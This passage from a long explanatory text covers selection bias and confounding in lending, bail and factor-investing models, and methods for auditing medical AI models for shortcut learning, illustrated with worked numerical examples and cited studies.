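Contraction works the same way for loans. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 of the applicants who look alike. The strict officer lends to the 500 with steady jobs, and 25 default. The lenient officer lends to 500 with steady jobs and 300 without, and 100 of these 800 borrowers default. To compare a model with the strict officer, the analyst takes the lenient officer's 800 loans and lets the model reject 300 of them. The model and the strict officer then have 500 loans each, and the analyst knows how every loan turned out. This model can't tell the applicants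 apart, so it rejects 300 at random and keeps about 62 defaults. Contraction correctly ranks it below the strict officer, who had 25.

The figure still makes the model look better than it is. On its own, the model would have picked 500 people at random from the full 1,000, and about 75 would have defaulted. It has only 62 defaults here because the lenient officer had already turned away 200 applicants without steady jobs. Contraction therefore evaluates the model only on applicants a lenient human has already screened, and it can't evaluate a policy more lenient than that human.

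*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) used the random assignment of judges in a larger study of bail. In one simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without increasing jailing. But the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, and contraction provides no outcomes for them, so the estimate also depends on assumptions about how they would have behaved if released. The paper also found that judges seemed to respond to noise as if it were useful information, which would explain how a model with less information could do better.

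These comparisons assume that assignment is random and that a decision-maker affects the outcome only through the decision. The second assumption is doubtful in lending if officers also set the loan amount or call borrowers who fall behind. It is complicated in bail too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set a bail amount, so whether a defendant stays in jail also depends on whether they can pay.

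Another objection is that a model may do better than decision-makers on one outcome but worse on the one they care about more. A judge may care more about violent crime than missed court dates, and a loan officer may care more about profit than defaults. More elaborate methods also don't remove the basic problem of unobserved outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of answers when decision-makers used unrecorded information. To get a single number, it must assume that decisions depended only on recorded facts and that every kind of case had some chance of acceptance.

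### The interest rate as an action

A lender also chooses a price. Riskier applicants usually get higher rates, and they may accept them more readily because they have fewer alternatives. Past rates are then confounded with both default and demand. Here is an invented lender with equal numbers of two kinds of applicant, who look alike in the data it uses for pricing:

| | Safer applicants | Riskier applicants |
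|---|---|---|
| Quoted 6% / quoted 10% | 80% / 20% | 20% / 80% |
| Accept a 6% offer | 70% | 80% |
| Accept a 10% offer | 10% | 50% |
| Default at either rate | 4% | 12% |

In the records, 72% of the people offered a 6% rate accepted it, as did 42% of those offered 10%. If money costs the lender 2% and each loan is $10,000, this suggests a yearly profit before defaults of $288 per applicant at 6% and $336 at 10%. But if the lender offered everyone 10%, only 30% would accept, and it would earn $240 per applicant. If it offered everyone 6%, 75% would accept, and it would earn $300. The 10% rate wrongly looks more profitable in the records because most of the people offered it were the ones most willing to pay it.

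The default data are misleading in the same way. Among borrowers in the records, 5.8% default at the lower interest rate and 11.6% at the higher one, although in this example the interest rate has no effect on whether anyone repays.

Bertsimas and Kallus (2016), in *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, looked for the demand problem in an American online car lender's records, which showed the rate each customer was quoted and whether they took the loan. Earlier researchers had predicted acceptance from the rate within groups of similar customers, then chosen the rate with the highest predicted profit. Bertsimas and Kallus adjusted for the customer's credit score, the loan's amount and length, whether the car was new, and whether the loan replaced an older one and, if so, the older loan's rate.

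They also built a test of whether a chosen rate earns less than the best possible one. It estimates the adjusted profit curve, measures the gap between its peak and the profit at the chosen rate, and resamples the data to see whether chance could explain the gap. They applied it to 16 customer groups:

| How the rate was chosen | Groups where it earned significantly less than the best rate |
|---|---|
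| Flexible curve, no adjustment | 13 |
| Logistic regression, no adjustment | 9 |
| Logistic regression, with adjustment | 2 |

On average, adjustment recovered 70% of the profit lost by the flexible curve and 36% of that lost by the unadjusted logistic regression.

Like the adjustment, the test is valid only if no confounder is missing. The dataset contained competitors' rates, the general level of interest rates and who had referred the customer, but the final analysis left out all three. The study also defined profit as the interest rate minus 2%, so it can't show how a higher rate affects default.

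Prediction without adjustment isn't always costly. Bertsimas and Kallus proved that it earns at least

1 − (average demand / maximum demand)²

of the best possible profit, provided that demand falls in a straight line with price, that prices and shifts in demand follow a joint normal distribution, and that prices tended to be lower when demand was higher. If average demand is a third of the maximum, that guarantees 89%. The last condition suits a shop that discounts the goods it advertises. It fails for the invented lender, whose keenest customers got the highest rates. In one of their simulations with confounding in that direction, the price chosen by prediction earned nothing at all.

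### Two random rates for one loan

Quoting rates at random would remove the confounding, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of the rate on repayment. If the invented lender did this, 8.3% of borrowers quoted 6% would default, compared with 10.7% of those quoted 10%. The rate still has no effect on anyone's repayment, but it changes who borrows, because most of the safer applicants turn down 10%.

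*Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) separated the effect of the interest rate on repayment from its effect on who borrows. In 2003 a South African lender mailed offers to about 58,000 former clients, each with a randomly chosen interest rate. After clients accepted, the lender gave some of them a lower rate, also chosen at random. Among people who accepted the same offer, a gap in repayment between those paying different rates is therefore an effect of the rate. Comparing people who paid the same rate after accepting different offers shows how the offer changed who borrowed.

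In the invented example, borrowers who had accepted a 10% interest rate would default 10.7% of the time, whether they were charged 10% or unexpectedly charged 6%. Borrowers who had accepted and paid 6% would default 8.3% of the time, and the whole difference would come from who chose to borrow at each rate.

In the real experiment, another randomly chosen group learned that they would get good rates on future loans if they repaid. Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that loan terms and incentives changed repayment, and weaker evidence that the offered rate attracted riskier people. They roughly estimated that 13% to 21% of defaults came from borrowers making less effort to repay.

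A lender that wants to change its advertised rate needs the sum of the two effects, while one that wants to reduce the rate on existing loans needs only the effect on repayment. The effects may differ in size at other lenders, because the offers in Karlan and Zinman's study went to former clients with good repayment records, in a market for short, expensive loans.

### What American supervisors ask for

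On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank supervisors in the United States replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

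According to the OCC, the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, and may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The exclusion does not cover ordinary machine-learned credit scores. But the guidance contains no enforceable standards. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

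The guidance therefore can't require a bank to approve a random sample of applicants, or to report how its model might perform on the people it rejects. Laws such as the ban on discrimination in lending still apply. An audit of granted loans can find some errors that affect fairness. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from an online lender and traced differences in profit between groups of borrowers to a model that misjudged their risk. The same comparison isn't possible for rejected applicants, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

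## Investing: factor models with the wrong controls

Investors have fuller records than lenders. Share prices are public, so investors can look up the return on every share, including those they decided not to buy. But many researchers have searched these records for profitable patterns, and even a real pattern can mislead investors.

Factor investing means choosing securities by measurable traits, called factors, that were associated with higher returns in the past. One well-known factor is value, meaning a high ratio of a company's book value (its assets minus its debts) to its market price. To measure a factor's reward, researchers often rank shares by the trait, buy the top fifth and sell the bottom fifth short (borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less). Others regress returns on the trait, with other traits as controls.

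Products based on several factors hold trillions of dollars, but the results have been weak. López de Prado (2023), in *Causal Factor Investing*, cites a broad index of four factors in American shares that gained 1.13% a year before costs between May 2007 and December 2022, less than short-term government bonds paid. He offers two explanations for such disappointments: some factors were coincidences that researchers found by trying many candidates, and others are real patterns whose causes researchers have misread.

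### Hundreds of factors and a stricter threshold

Researchers usually judge a factor by its t-statistic, the average return divided by its standard error. The traditional threshold is about 2, which a useless factor passes 5% of the time. If researchers try 1,000 useless factors, about 50 will pass.

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, point out that researchers have already published hundreds of papers and proposed hundreds of factors to explain why some shares earn more than others. They argue that a new factor needs a t-statistic above 3.0, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Only about 3 of the 1,000 useless traits would pass that threshold, but if people tried 10,000, about 27 would pass. The right threshold therefore depends on how many traits people have tried, which is hard to know because failed attempts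 usually go unpublished.

If a factor's return was a coincidence, it should disappear in later data. McLean and Pontiff checked this for 97 published predictors of share returns in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). In the original studies' data, buying the best fifth of shares and shorting the worst fifth earned an average of 0.58% a month. The return was 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

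The first fall is an upper limit on the effect of chance, because part of it may have come from investors who read early drafts and began trading. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern from the publication. Trading volume in the affected shares rose after publication, and returns fell less where trading against the pattern was costly or risky.

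Newer factors have disappointed more than older ones. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* studies the fall in factors' Sharpe ratios (the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the volatility of returns) and finds that the fall is 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication. This could be because investors copy factors faster or because researchers search more. Other variables that predict the fall, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the factor, suggest that the cause is searching.

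### The reply that most factors replicate

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reject the view that most factors are false. They start from a 2020 study by Hou, Xue and Zhang, in which only 35% of factors had a statistically significant return, and show how the share changes with each choice in the analysis:

| Step | Factors that replicate |
|---|---|
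| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Longer data, 15 more factors, different construction | 55.6% |
| Leave out factors that were not significant in the original studies | 61.3% |
| Count only the return beyond what market risk explains | 82.4% |
| Add a standard correction for multiple testing | 75.6% |
| Use a Bayesian correction instead | 82.4% |

The Bayesian correction starts by assuming that no factor earns anything beyond its market risk, which pulls every estimate towards zero. It also counts evidence for one factor towards similar factors. The study's 153 factors fall into 13 themes, so if many versions of value did well, each becomes more credible. The share was again 82.4% when Jensen and colleagues used data from 93 countries. They add that a decline after publication should be expected if estimates start out somewhat too high, although the actual decline was a little larger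 than their model predicted.

Two of the three authors work at AQR, a fund manager, but the case against pure coincidence is strong, because a fluke in American data would rarely repeat abroad. The evidence about causes is weaker. If the same unmeasured confounder affects every market, the pattern will replicate in all of them, just as a hidden difference between patients could have produced the same result across the hospitals in the vasopressin study. Evidence shared across similar factors has a related weakness, because those factors can just as easily share a flaw.

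The largest increase in the table, from 61.3% to 82.4%, came from adjusting for market movements. Whether that adjustment is right depends on which variables cause which.

### Leaving out a control

López de Prado argues that factor investors make causal claims without admitting it. A value fund buys exposure to one trait, rather than simply buying the shares with the highest predicted returns, on the theory that the market rewards that trait separately from all others. The fund therefore needs to estimate the effect of value alone, which a regression can do only with the right controls.

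Momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising, may confound the relationship between value and returns, because a recent rise makes a share more expensive relative to its book value and may also affect its next return. Suppose one unit of exposure to value earns 1% a year and one unit of exposure to momentum earns 2%. A fund buys cheap shares and shorts expensive ones, many of which have just risen. If this gives it one unit of value and minus one unit of momentum, it loses 1% a year, even though its exposure to value earns a positive return.

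In *Why Has Factor Investing Failed?*, López de Prado and Zoonekynd (2024) prove that a misspecified model can produce this kind of loss systematically, even if every reward stays constant and the model gets each reward's sign right.

The same error can make a constant reward seem to change over time. Let Z be the confounder, and suppose that the trait and the return follow

X = δZ + v

Y = βX + γZ + u

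where Z, v and u are independent, and Z and v have variance 1. Regressing Y on X alone gives

β + γδ / (1 + δ²)

instead of β. If β is 0.2 and γ is 1, the estimate is 0.6 when δ is 0.5, but −0.2 when δ is −0.5. Investors would conclude that the market had started to punish the trait, when only its relation to the confounder had changed. López de Prado thinks this may explain many reports that rewards vary over time. It is a simpler explanation than a change in investors' tastes, but the formula alone can't show which one is correct in a given case.

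A mistake in the data can also act as a confounder. Suppose a bond is worth 100, but a database lists it at 98 this month and correctly at 100 the next. The bond looks cheap, and then it appears to earn 2% that nobody could have earned:

cheap on paper ← price error → high recorded return

*The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026) shows that errors of this kind mechanically create a false premium when the same faulty price is used both to rank bonds and to calculate their returns. Sorting on a trait that doesn't depend on the price may still misrank bonds, but it does not create this premium.

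### Adding one control too many

A researcher who worries about missing confounders might add every available control. That fails if one of them is a collider, a common effect of the trait and the return. Suppose analysts give each company a score at the end of the year, and raise it both for companies with the trait and for companies whose shares did well:

Y = 0.5X + e

Z = X + Y + v

X is the trait, Y is the return and Z is the score. X, e and v are independent, each with variance 1. Regressing Y on X alone gives the correct effect, +0.5, and leaves an unexplained variance of 1.

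To see what happens when Z is added, substitute the first equation into the second, which gives Z − 1.5X = e + v. Since e and v vary equally, the best guess for e is half of that sum. The regression therefore finds

Y = 0.5X + 0.5(Z − 1.5X) + remainder = −0.25X + 0.5Z + remainder

The coefficient on the trait changes from +0.5 to −0.25, the unexplained variance halves to 0.5, and the share of variance explained rises from 20% to 60%. The negative sign is wrong as a guide to buying shares, but it makes sense as a description of the records, because among companies with the same score, those with more of the trait needed a lower return to reach it.

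A fund that trusts the better-fitting model buys shares with little of the trait and shorts those with a lot. If it buys at X = −1 and shorts at X = +1, the model predicts a gain of 0.5 for shares with the same score, but the fund loses 1 on average. The wrong model would also fit held-out data better, because those records include the scores. The fund can't use the scores to improve its forecast, since analysts assign them only after the returns are known.

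López de Prado simulated a similar case in which the trait had no effect on returns. Adding the collider produced a statistically significant negative effect and a better fit. He suggests that the Fama-French three-factor model, which explains returns by the market, company size and value, may contain this error. If size and returns both influence the ratio of book value to price, controlling for that ratio could create a false link between them. He concedes that his causal diagram may be wrong.

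This criticism is strongest for regressions whose controls cover the same period as the returns. A ratio recorded in June can't be an effect of July's return, and McLean and Pontiff studied only predictors that investors could have known before the month in question. In the example, ranking shares by the trait without controlling for the score would have given the right sign.

López de Prado and Zoonekynd (2025), in *Causality and Factor Investing*, looked for colliders in Barra's commercial risk models. They ran a causal discovery algorithm, which infers a causal diagram from patterns of correlation, on the daily factor returns in 85 models. They list 26 cases in which adding a collider improved the fit and reversed the sign of a coefficient. In the Chilean model, for instance, the coefficient of growth on earnings yield went from 0.082 to −0.028, while the share of variance explained rose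 from 10% to 23%.

The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Each case appears twice with identical figures, mostly for the long-term and short-term versions of one model, so there are 13 separate results. Some of the coefficients are close to zero both before and after the change. The regressions also use one factor to explain another rather than to explain share returns, and a sign counts as "correct" only if the algorithm found the right diagram.

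### Forecasts that make money without a cause

A small investor's purchase hardly affects the share price, so a good forecast may be enough to decide whether to buy. López de Prado accepts this for funds that trade on a model's overall prediction, because biased coefficients can still add up to a profitable forecast. He objects to funds that sell exposure to a single trait.

With coauthors he has since gone further. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2025), in *Causal Factor Analysis is a Necessary Condition for Investment Efficiency*, argue that without causal models investors can't build efficient portfolios, meaning those with the highest expected return for their risk. Rodriguez Dominguez (2025), in *Is Causality Necessary for Efficient Portfolios?*, disputes this for the standard method, which weighs expected returns against variance. In that setting, a portfolio built on an imperfect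 forecast has the Sharpe ratio

Sharpe of the forecast = cos θ × best possible Sharpe

where θ is the angle between the forecast returns and the true expected ones, after allowing for risk. Suppose two unrelated, equally risky shares have true expected returns of 3% and 1% above the safe rate, and a model predicts 1% for both. The cosine is 0.89, so the investor keeps 89% of the best possible ratio despite a poor model. Performance declines gradually as the forecast gets worse, and becomes negative only when the angle exceeds 90 degrees.

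The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Rodriguez Dominguez would also expect a loss in the collider example, because the forecast there points the wrong way. They disagree about how often this happens, which mathematics can't settle. Rodriguez Dominguez's condition is also hard to verify, since nobody knows the true expected returns, and a forecast that pointed the right way last year may not do so next year. Both sides have a professional interest in the question, as López de Prado and Zoonekynd work for Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund and Rodriguez Dominguez works for a Spanish bank.

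### Which diagram is right?

Even the link between one share and the market has several possible explanations, and *Rethinking Beta* (2025) draws seven of them as causal diagrams. In the one it finds most plausible, news about the economy moves both, so beta, the usual measure of a share's sensitivity to the market, doesn't measure an effect of the market on the share. But a very large company can also move the index that contains it. The correct controls depend on which diagram is right, and price records alone are often not enough to determine that.

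López de Prado replies that stating a causal diagram at least gives critics something to test. In his illustrative theory of value, investors notice that a share is cheap, buy orders exceed sell orders, and the price rises. Companies publish new accounts at different times, so a researcher could compare orders for shares whose valuation ratio has just been updated with orders for shares still awaiting an update. This would test one arrow in the diagram without relying on past returns. The proposal is good, but each arrow needs its own test, and the timing of accounts may not be random.

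A diagram that correctly describes the past can also fail to describe the future. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one government policy can fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This argument, now called the Lucas critique, applies to investing because a factor's past return came from a market in which few people were trading on it. When many funds buy the same cheap shares, they raise the price and reduce the later return.

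The fall in returns after publication fits this account, but perhaps only for American shares. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Jacobs and Müller that found a reliable decline only in the United States.

Knowing the cause of a pattern could help an investor judge whether it will last. If value shares earn more because they are riskier, publicizing the pattern shouldn't remove the reward, since investors will still want payment for the risk. If they earn more because other investors misjudge them, the reward should shrink as those investors learn. A correlation between value and returns is compatible with both explanations.

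### Causal portfolios out of sample

López de Prado and Zoonekynd give investors a seven-step checklist, from choosing variables to correcting for multiple tests, but do not report whether portfolios built with causal methods do better in new data. Evidence that they do would strengthen the argument for these methods.

Muthu (2026), in *Portfolio Optimisation with Causal Networks*, modified hierarchical risk parity, a method that groups shares that move together and gives less money to riskier groups. Muthu replaced the correlations with a causal diagram that an algorithm redrew each month from up to two years of past returns, and tested this on 99 large American companies from 2007 to 2024. Compared with the ordinary method, the yearly Sharpe ratio changed by between −0.017 and +0.013, depending on how much past data the algorithm used, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

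He then separated the links between shares from the direction of the arrows. Using only the links made the portfolios slightly worse, and adding the directions made up for it. But removing the market's overall movement from the data, without any causal diagram, worked just as well, so the directions themselves weren't responsible for the improvement.

The study could have detected a difference as small as about 0.047 in the Sharpe ratio, so a large benefit from this method is unlikely. In a further test from January 2025 to August 2026, the causal portfolios did better than the ordinary ones for every length of past data. If precision grows with the square root of time, a test that short could reliably detect only differences of about 0.16 or more, so the result may be luck. Muthu tested how to divide money among shares, whereas López de Prado's argument is about which controls belong in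 a factor model. A direct test of that argument would run two versions of the same factor fund, one with controls chosen by fit and the other with controls chosen from a diagram published in advance.

Machine-learned trading policies are also hard to test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes reinforcement learning algorithms as brittle and dependent on accurate simulators, but it leaves trading to other surveys and so does not assess whether learned policies beat ordinary ones out of sample. An accurate market simulator would have to include the responses of other traders. Replaying old prices is much easier, but it assumes that the policy's own orders would not have moved them. A policy that buys heavily can therefore look profitable in the replay because it buys at the old prices, which its orders would have pushed up.

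## Checking the data and the trained model before deployment

Researchers found some of the errors described so far partly by luck. They found the asthma pattern because one of eight methods happened to produce readable rules, and Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted emergency X-rays only while looking through images by hand. A team can search more systematically and start before training a model.

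### Auditing the dataset

G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, scores each recorded attribute of a dataset, such as a patient's age or the year of a picture, by how easily a model could use it as a shortcut. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) look for attributes that provide information about the label (utility) and that a model can recover from the input (detectability). A network that receives only pixels can't use a hospital name recorded in a spreadsheet as a shortcut unless the pixels also reveal the hospital.

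Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the two invented hospitals from the section on medical images, 36% and 4% of the X-rays showed pneumonia. The uncertainty about whether a random patient is ill is 0.72 bits, and it falls to 0.59 bits on average once we know the hospital. The mutual information is therefore only 0.13 bits, yet a classifier that used only the hospital had an AUC of 0.75. G-AUDIT also adjusts the score for chance and for the initial uncertainty, but small values can still matter.

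G-AUDIT measures detectability by training a separate model to predict the attribute from the input, then calculating the mutual information between its predictions on held-out cases and the true values. If the disease affects the image, this model might predict the attribute by recognising the disease, such as by using signs of cancer to predict that a patient is older. G-AUDIT deals with this by training one model on the ill patients and another on the healthy ones. It doesn't split the patients when the input determines the label, because the label is then a collider and splitting by it could create a false association.

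Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignant or benign as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size have nothing to do with cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic a picture came from. The researchers resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but a network could still recover the original height. Skin colour is fairly easy to detect, but a model would gain nothing here by using it as a shortcut. A model may still work less well on some skin colours because it has seen too few examples of them.

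To translate utility into a possible loss of accuracy, the researchers added an artificial mark that a network can always detect. During training, the mark agreed with the label just often enough to have a chosen utility. They then tested the network on images where the mark always contradicted the label. When the mark had the same utility as the year and the image size, the AUC was about 0.2 lower than on images where the mark agreed with the label as often as in training. This is a severe test. If half the images were malignant, a mark with a utility of 0.05 would agree with the label about 63% of the time in training. At a new clinic, the camera is more likely to be unrelated to cancer than to indicate the wrong diagnosis every time.

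In records from 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. The skin audit's exclusion of every image with a missing attribute is therefore questionable, because the gaps may have differed between clinics. In a third dataset, of doctors' notes that might contain stigmatising language, the medical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. A model that recognises the specialty can still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the children's-clinic patients were Black.

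The audit can score only what somebody recorded, which is its main limitation. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), which reports the method's publication in npj Digital Medicine, describes skin images from two clinics that used different cameras. One clinic also placed rulers in its photographs, but the table has no attribute for whether a picture contains a ruler. An investigator might trace the image size to the clinic and then find the rulers, but a team that removed only the traces of the camera would leave the rulers in place. For the thousand patients, nobody recorded severity, so an investigator would have no clue to it.

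A high score also doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Drenkow and colleagues point out that a medically relevant feature can score high on both measures, so an expert has to judge each high-scoring feature. Mutual information doesn't help here because it has no sign, so it can't show whether a feature is linked to a higher or lower risk. In the pneumonia records, the audit could have shown that asthma was informative about death, but not that asthma seemed to prevent it.

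### Results by subgroup

The simplest test of a trained model is to calculate its results separately for different groups of patients. The best groups for finding a shortcut are patients who have the disease without the shortcut feature, or the feature without the disease. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, and 800 of them show a treatment tube. If a model detects 95% of the cases with a tube and 50% of those without, its overall detection rate is 86%, and the hospital would have to split the results by tube to see that the model misses half of the untreated patients.

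This requires a record of which images show a tube. It also requires enough cases, as *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) notes in its review of detection methods. With only 20 untreated patients in the test set, a detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

A gap in a model's performance between groups is hard to interpret. In a medical model, for example, the disease may be harder to see in one group, or that group's labels may be less reliable. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* covers 467 studies and finds that researchers often treat a difference in performance between subgroups as evidence of bias but mostly leave the causes of bias unexplained. In 200 of the studies, researchers identified bias without offering a way to reduce it.

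### Testing at another hospital

Testing a model at an outside site can reveal spurious correlations that the team didn't already suspect. If the model relies on something peculiar to its original hospital, such as a metal marker, its accuracy should fall elsewhere.

Testing a model at a new site can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut doesn't work there. The pneumonia model could have predicted deaths accurately at many hospitals because they all gave asthmatics extra care.

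A small calculation shows how little a pass can mean. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model relies on a shortcut. A sound model passes an outside test 95% of the time, while a model with a shortcut passes only if the new site shares it. If 80% of the available sites do, the probability of a shortcut after a pass is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 46%

so the test has hardly changed anything. If only 20% of sites share the shortcut, a pass lowers the probability to 17%. Adding more sites of the same kind doesn't help much either, because they tend to pass or fail together. A team should therefore choose a site for its differences, for example a hospital with other scanners, or one that treats asthmatics on ordinary wards.

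Failing a test at a new hospital isn't conclusive either, because accuracy can also drop when the hospital defines the disease differently or sees patients who are harder to diagnose. According to *Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026), researchers routinely report such drops but know little about which features of a study predict them.

### Changing one feature

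A more direct test is to change the suspect feature and keep everything else the same, as the Waymo engineers did when they erased the stop sign. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this into a score for images. They take images without a certain mark that the model has not assigned to class j, add the mark, and count how many it now assigns to j:

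score = P(prediction is j with the mark | prediction was not j without it)

They count a model as relying on the mark if the score is above 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every mark and every class.

With text, the change can be a single word. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang, Wang and Yang with 20 teams of language models, combining five models with four ways of communicating. The teams rated the urgency of emergency cases based on 120 real patient records. The researchers copied each case and changed only the patient's description, for instance from "male" to "Black male". In 57 of 60 runs, the teams rated the Black version as more urgent, and the other three runs showed no difference.

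A comparison of group averages can miss such an effect because it compares different patients. If the Black patients in a dataset had less urgent conditions, a model that overrated their urgency could still give both groups the same average. Comparing two copies of the same case avoids this problem. However, adding any descriptor might change the rating, so the fairest comparison is between two copies with different descriptors. The experiment allows this comparison because it also included versions marked White, Hispanic and Asian.

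The test shows whether a model responds to a feature, but not whether it should. It can also miss reliance on a feature that has substitutes. If someone changes "asthma" to "no asthma" but leaves the wheezing in the file, the score may barely change, even if the model gives asthmatics low scores because of both the diagnosis and the wheezing. Changing one measurement alone can also produce a record of a patient who couldn't exist, which was a weakness of the counterfactual clinical audit in sepsis. Finally, the team can test only the features it thinks of.

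### Heat maps and shortcuts nobody suspected

An image network has no readable curves like those of the pneumonia model, so researchers have built tools that try to explain its predictions after training. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these tools would alert someone to a shortcut they didn't already suspect.

They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in one class. They then used three kinds of explanation to compare networks that had learned the shortcut with normal ones. Heat maps, which DeGrave and colleagues also used, highlight influential pixels. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The third kind lists the training images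 that most influenced a prediction.

Researchers who already knew about the tag could find it with heat maps. They scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical and above 0.75 counts as high. For bone age, the four kinds of heat map scored 0.65 to 0.81. But maps from normal networks, which did not use the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for bone age and 0.73 to 0.81 for the dog task when the images contained it. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on it. The maps did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

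Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one, where a heat map has no tag to highlight. For three of the four methods, the maps from faulty and normal networks were only weakly similar on such images (0.35 to 0.39 for bone age). But an engineer with a single network has no normal one for comparison, and a difference between two maps doesn't reveal its cause. Concept scores can also miss a tag the user doesn't know about, because the user has to choose which concepts to test.

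Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning |
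|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered participants' rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, but participants clearly rejected it only when they had both a warning and concept scores. Professional auditors might do better, and people who examine a real hospital's X-rays often know what kinds of shortcut to expect, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

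*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes another way to score explanation tools and argues that some may be able to detect shortcuts nobody suspected. But a person may not notice a difference that a statistical score can detect.

### Searching for unusual reasoning

Newer methods search for groups of images that a network processes unusually, instead of having a person inspect heat maps one at a time. Pahde and colleagues tested several of these methods on skin images, chest X-rays, pictures of the digestive tract and heart recordings.

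One method calculates how much each of a network's internal units contributed to each prediction and groups images with similar contributions. A small, separate group may consist of images that share a shortcut. Another method groups the units instead, to find those that respond to something odd. In a network trained to detect melanoma, the two methods found groups that corresponded to rulers, white hair, a bluish tint and the black circle left by a microscope. The skin images came from the 2019 collection that Drenkow and colleagues had audited, but their audit had no column for rulers.

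Internal units were more informative than pixels. The researchers found the black circle by grouping ordinary heat maps, because it is always in the same place. But the images with rulers were scattered across the groups, because a ruler can lie anywhere in the picture.

After finding a few images with a shortcut, a team can use the network to find more. It trains a simple classifier to separate the network's internal activity on images with and without the ruler, which gives a direction h. For a new image x with internal activity a(x), the score

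s = h · a(x)

is higher if the image is likely to contain a ruler. A person checks the highest-scoring images, corrects the labels and repeats the process. This creates the missing column, which the team can then use for an audit or a subgroup test.

These methods still need an expert, because unusual reasoning may be a correct response to a rare form of the disease. They can also miss a shortcut that is too common to look unusual. Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to some of the digestive-tract images and static noise to some of the heart recordings, and neither was always an outlier. Artificially brightened chest X-rays were hard to spot by grouping units but easy to spot by grouping images. Together, the methods found every shortcut the researchers considered. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted those shortcuts or already knew of them, so the result doesn't show how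 many others the methods missed.

*AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* describes a related approach, in which a model trained on medical images and text checks a dataset for named concepts. This could also add columns for attributes that nobody recorded, as long as someone thinks to name them.

Another response is to run many detectors and count how many agree. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detectors in one program. Many of them test whether a network's internal summary of an image reveals more about an attribute, such as the patient's sex, than the diagnosis would. The researchers tried 12 detectors on artificial data with no shortcut in it, and three of them reported one every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms. But when the data contained a weak shortcut, only five detectors reported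 it, including the three that always report one, so the seven-detector rule would have missed it.

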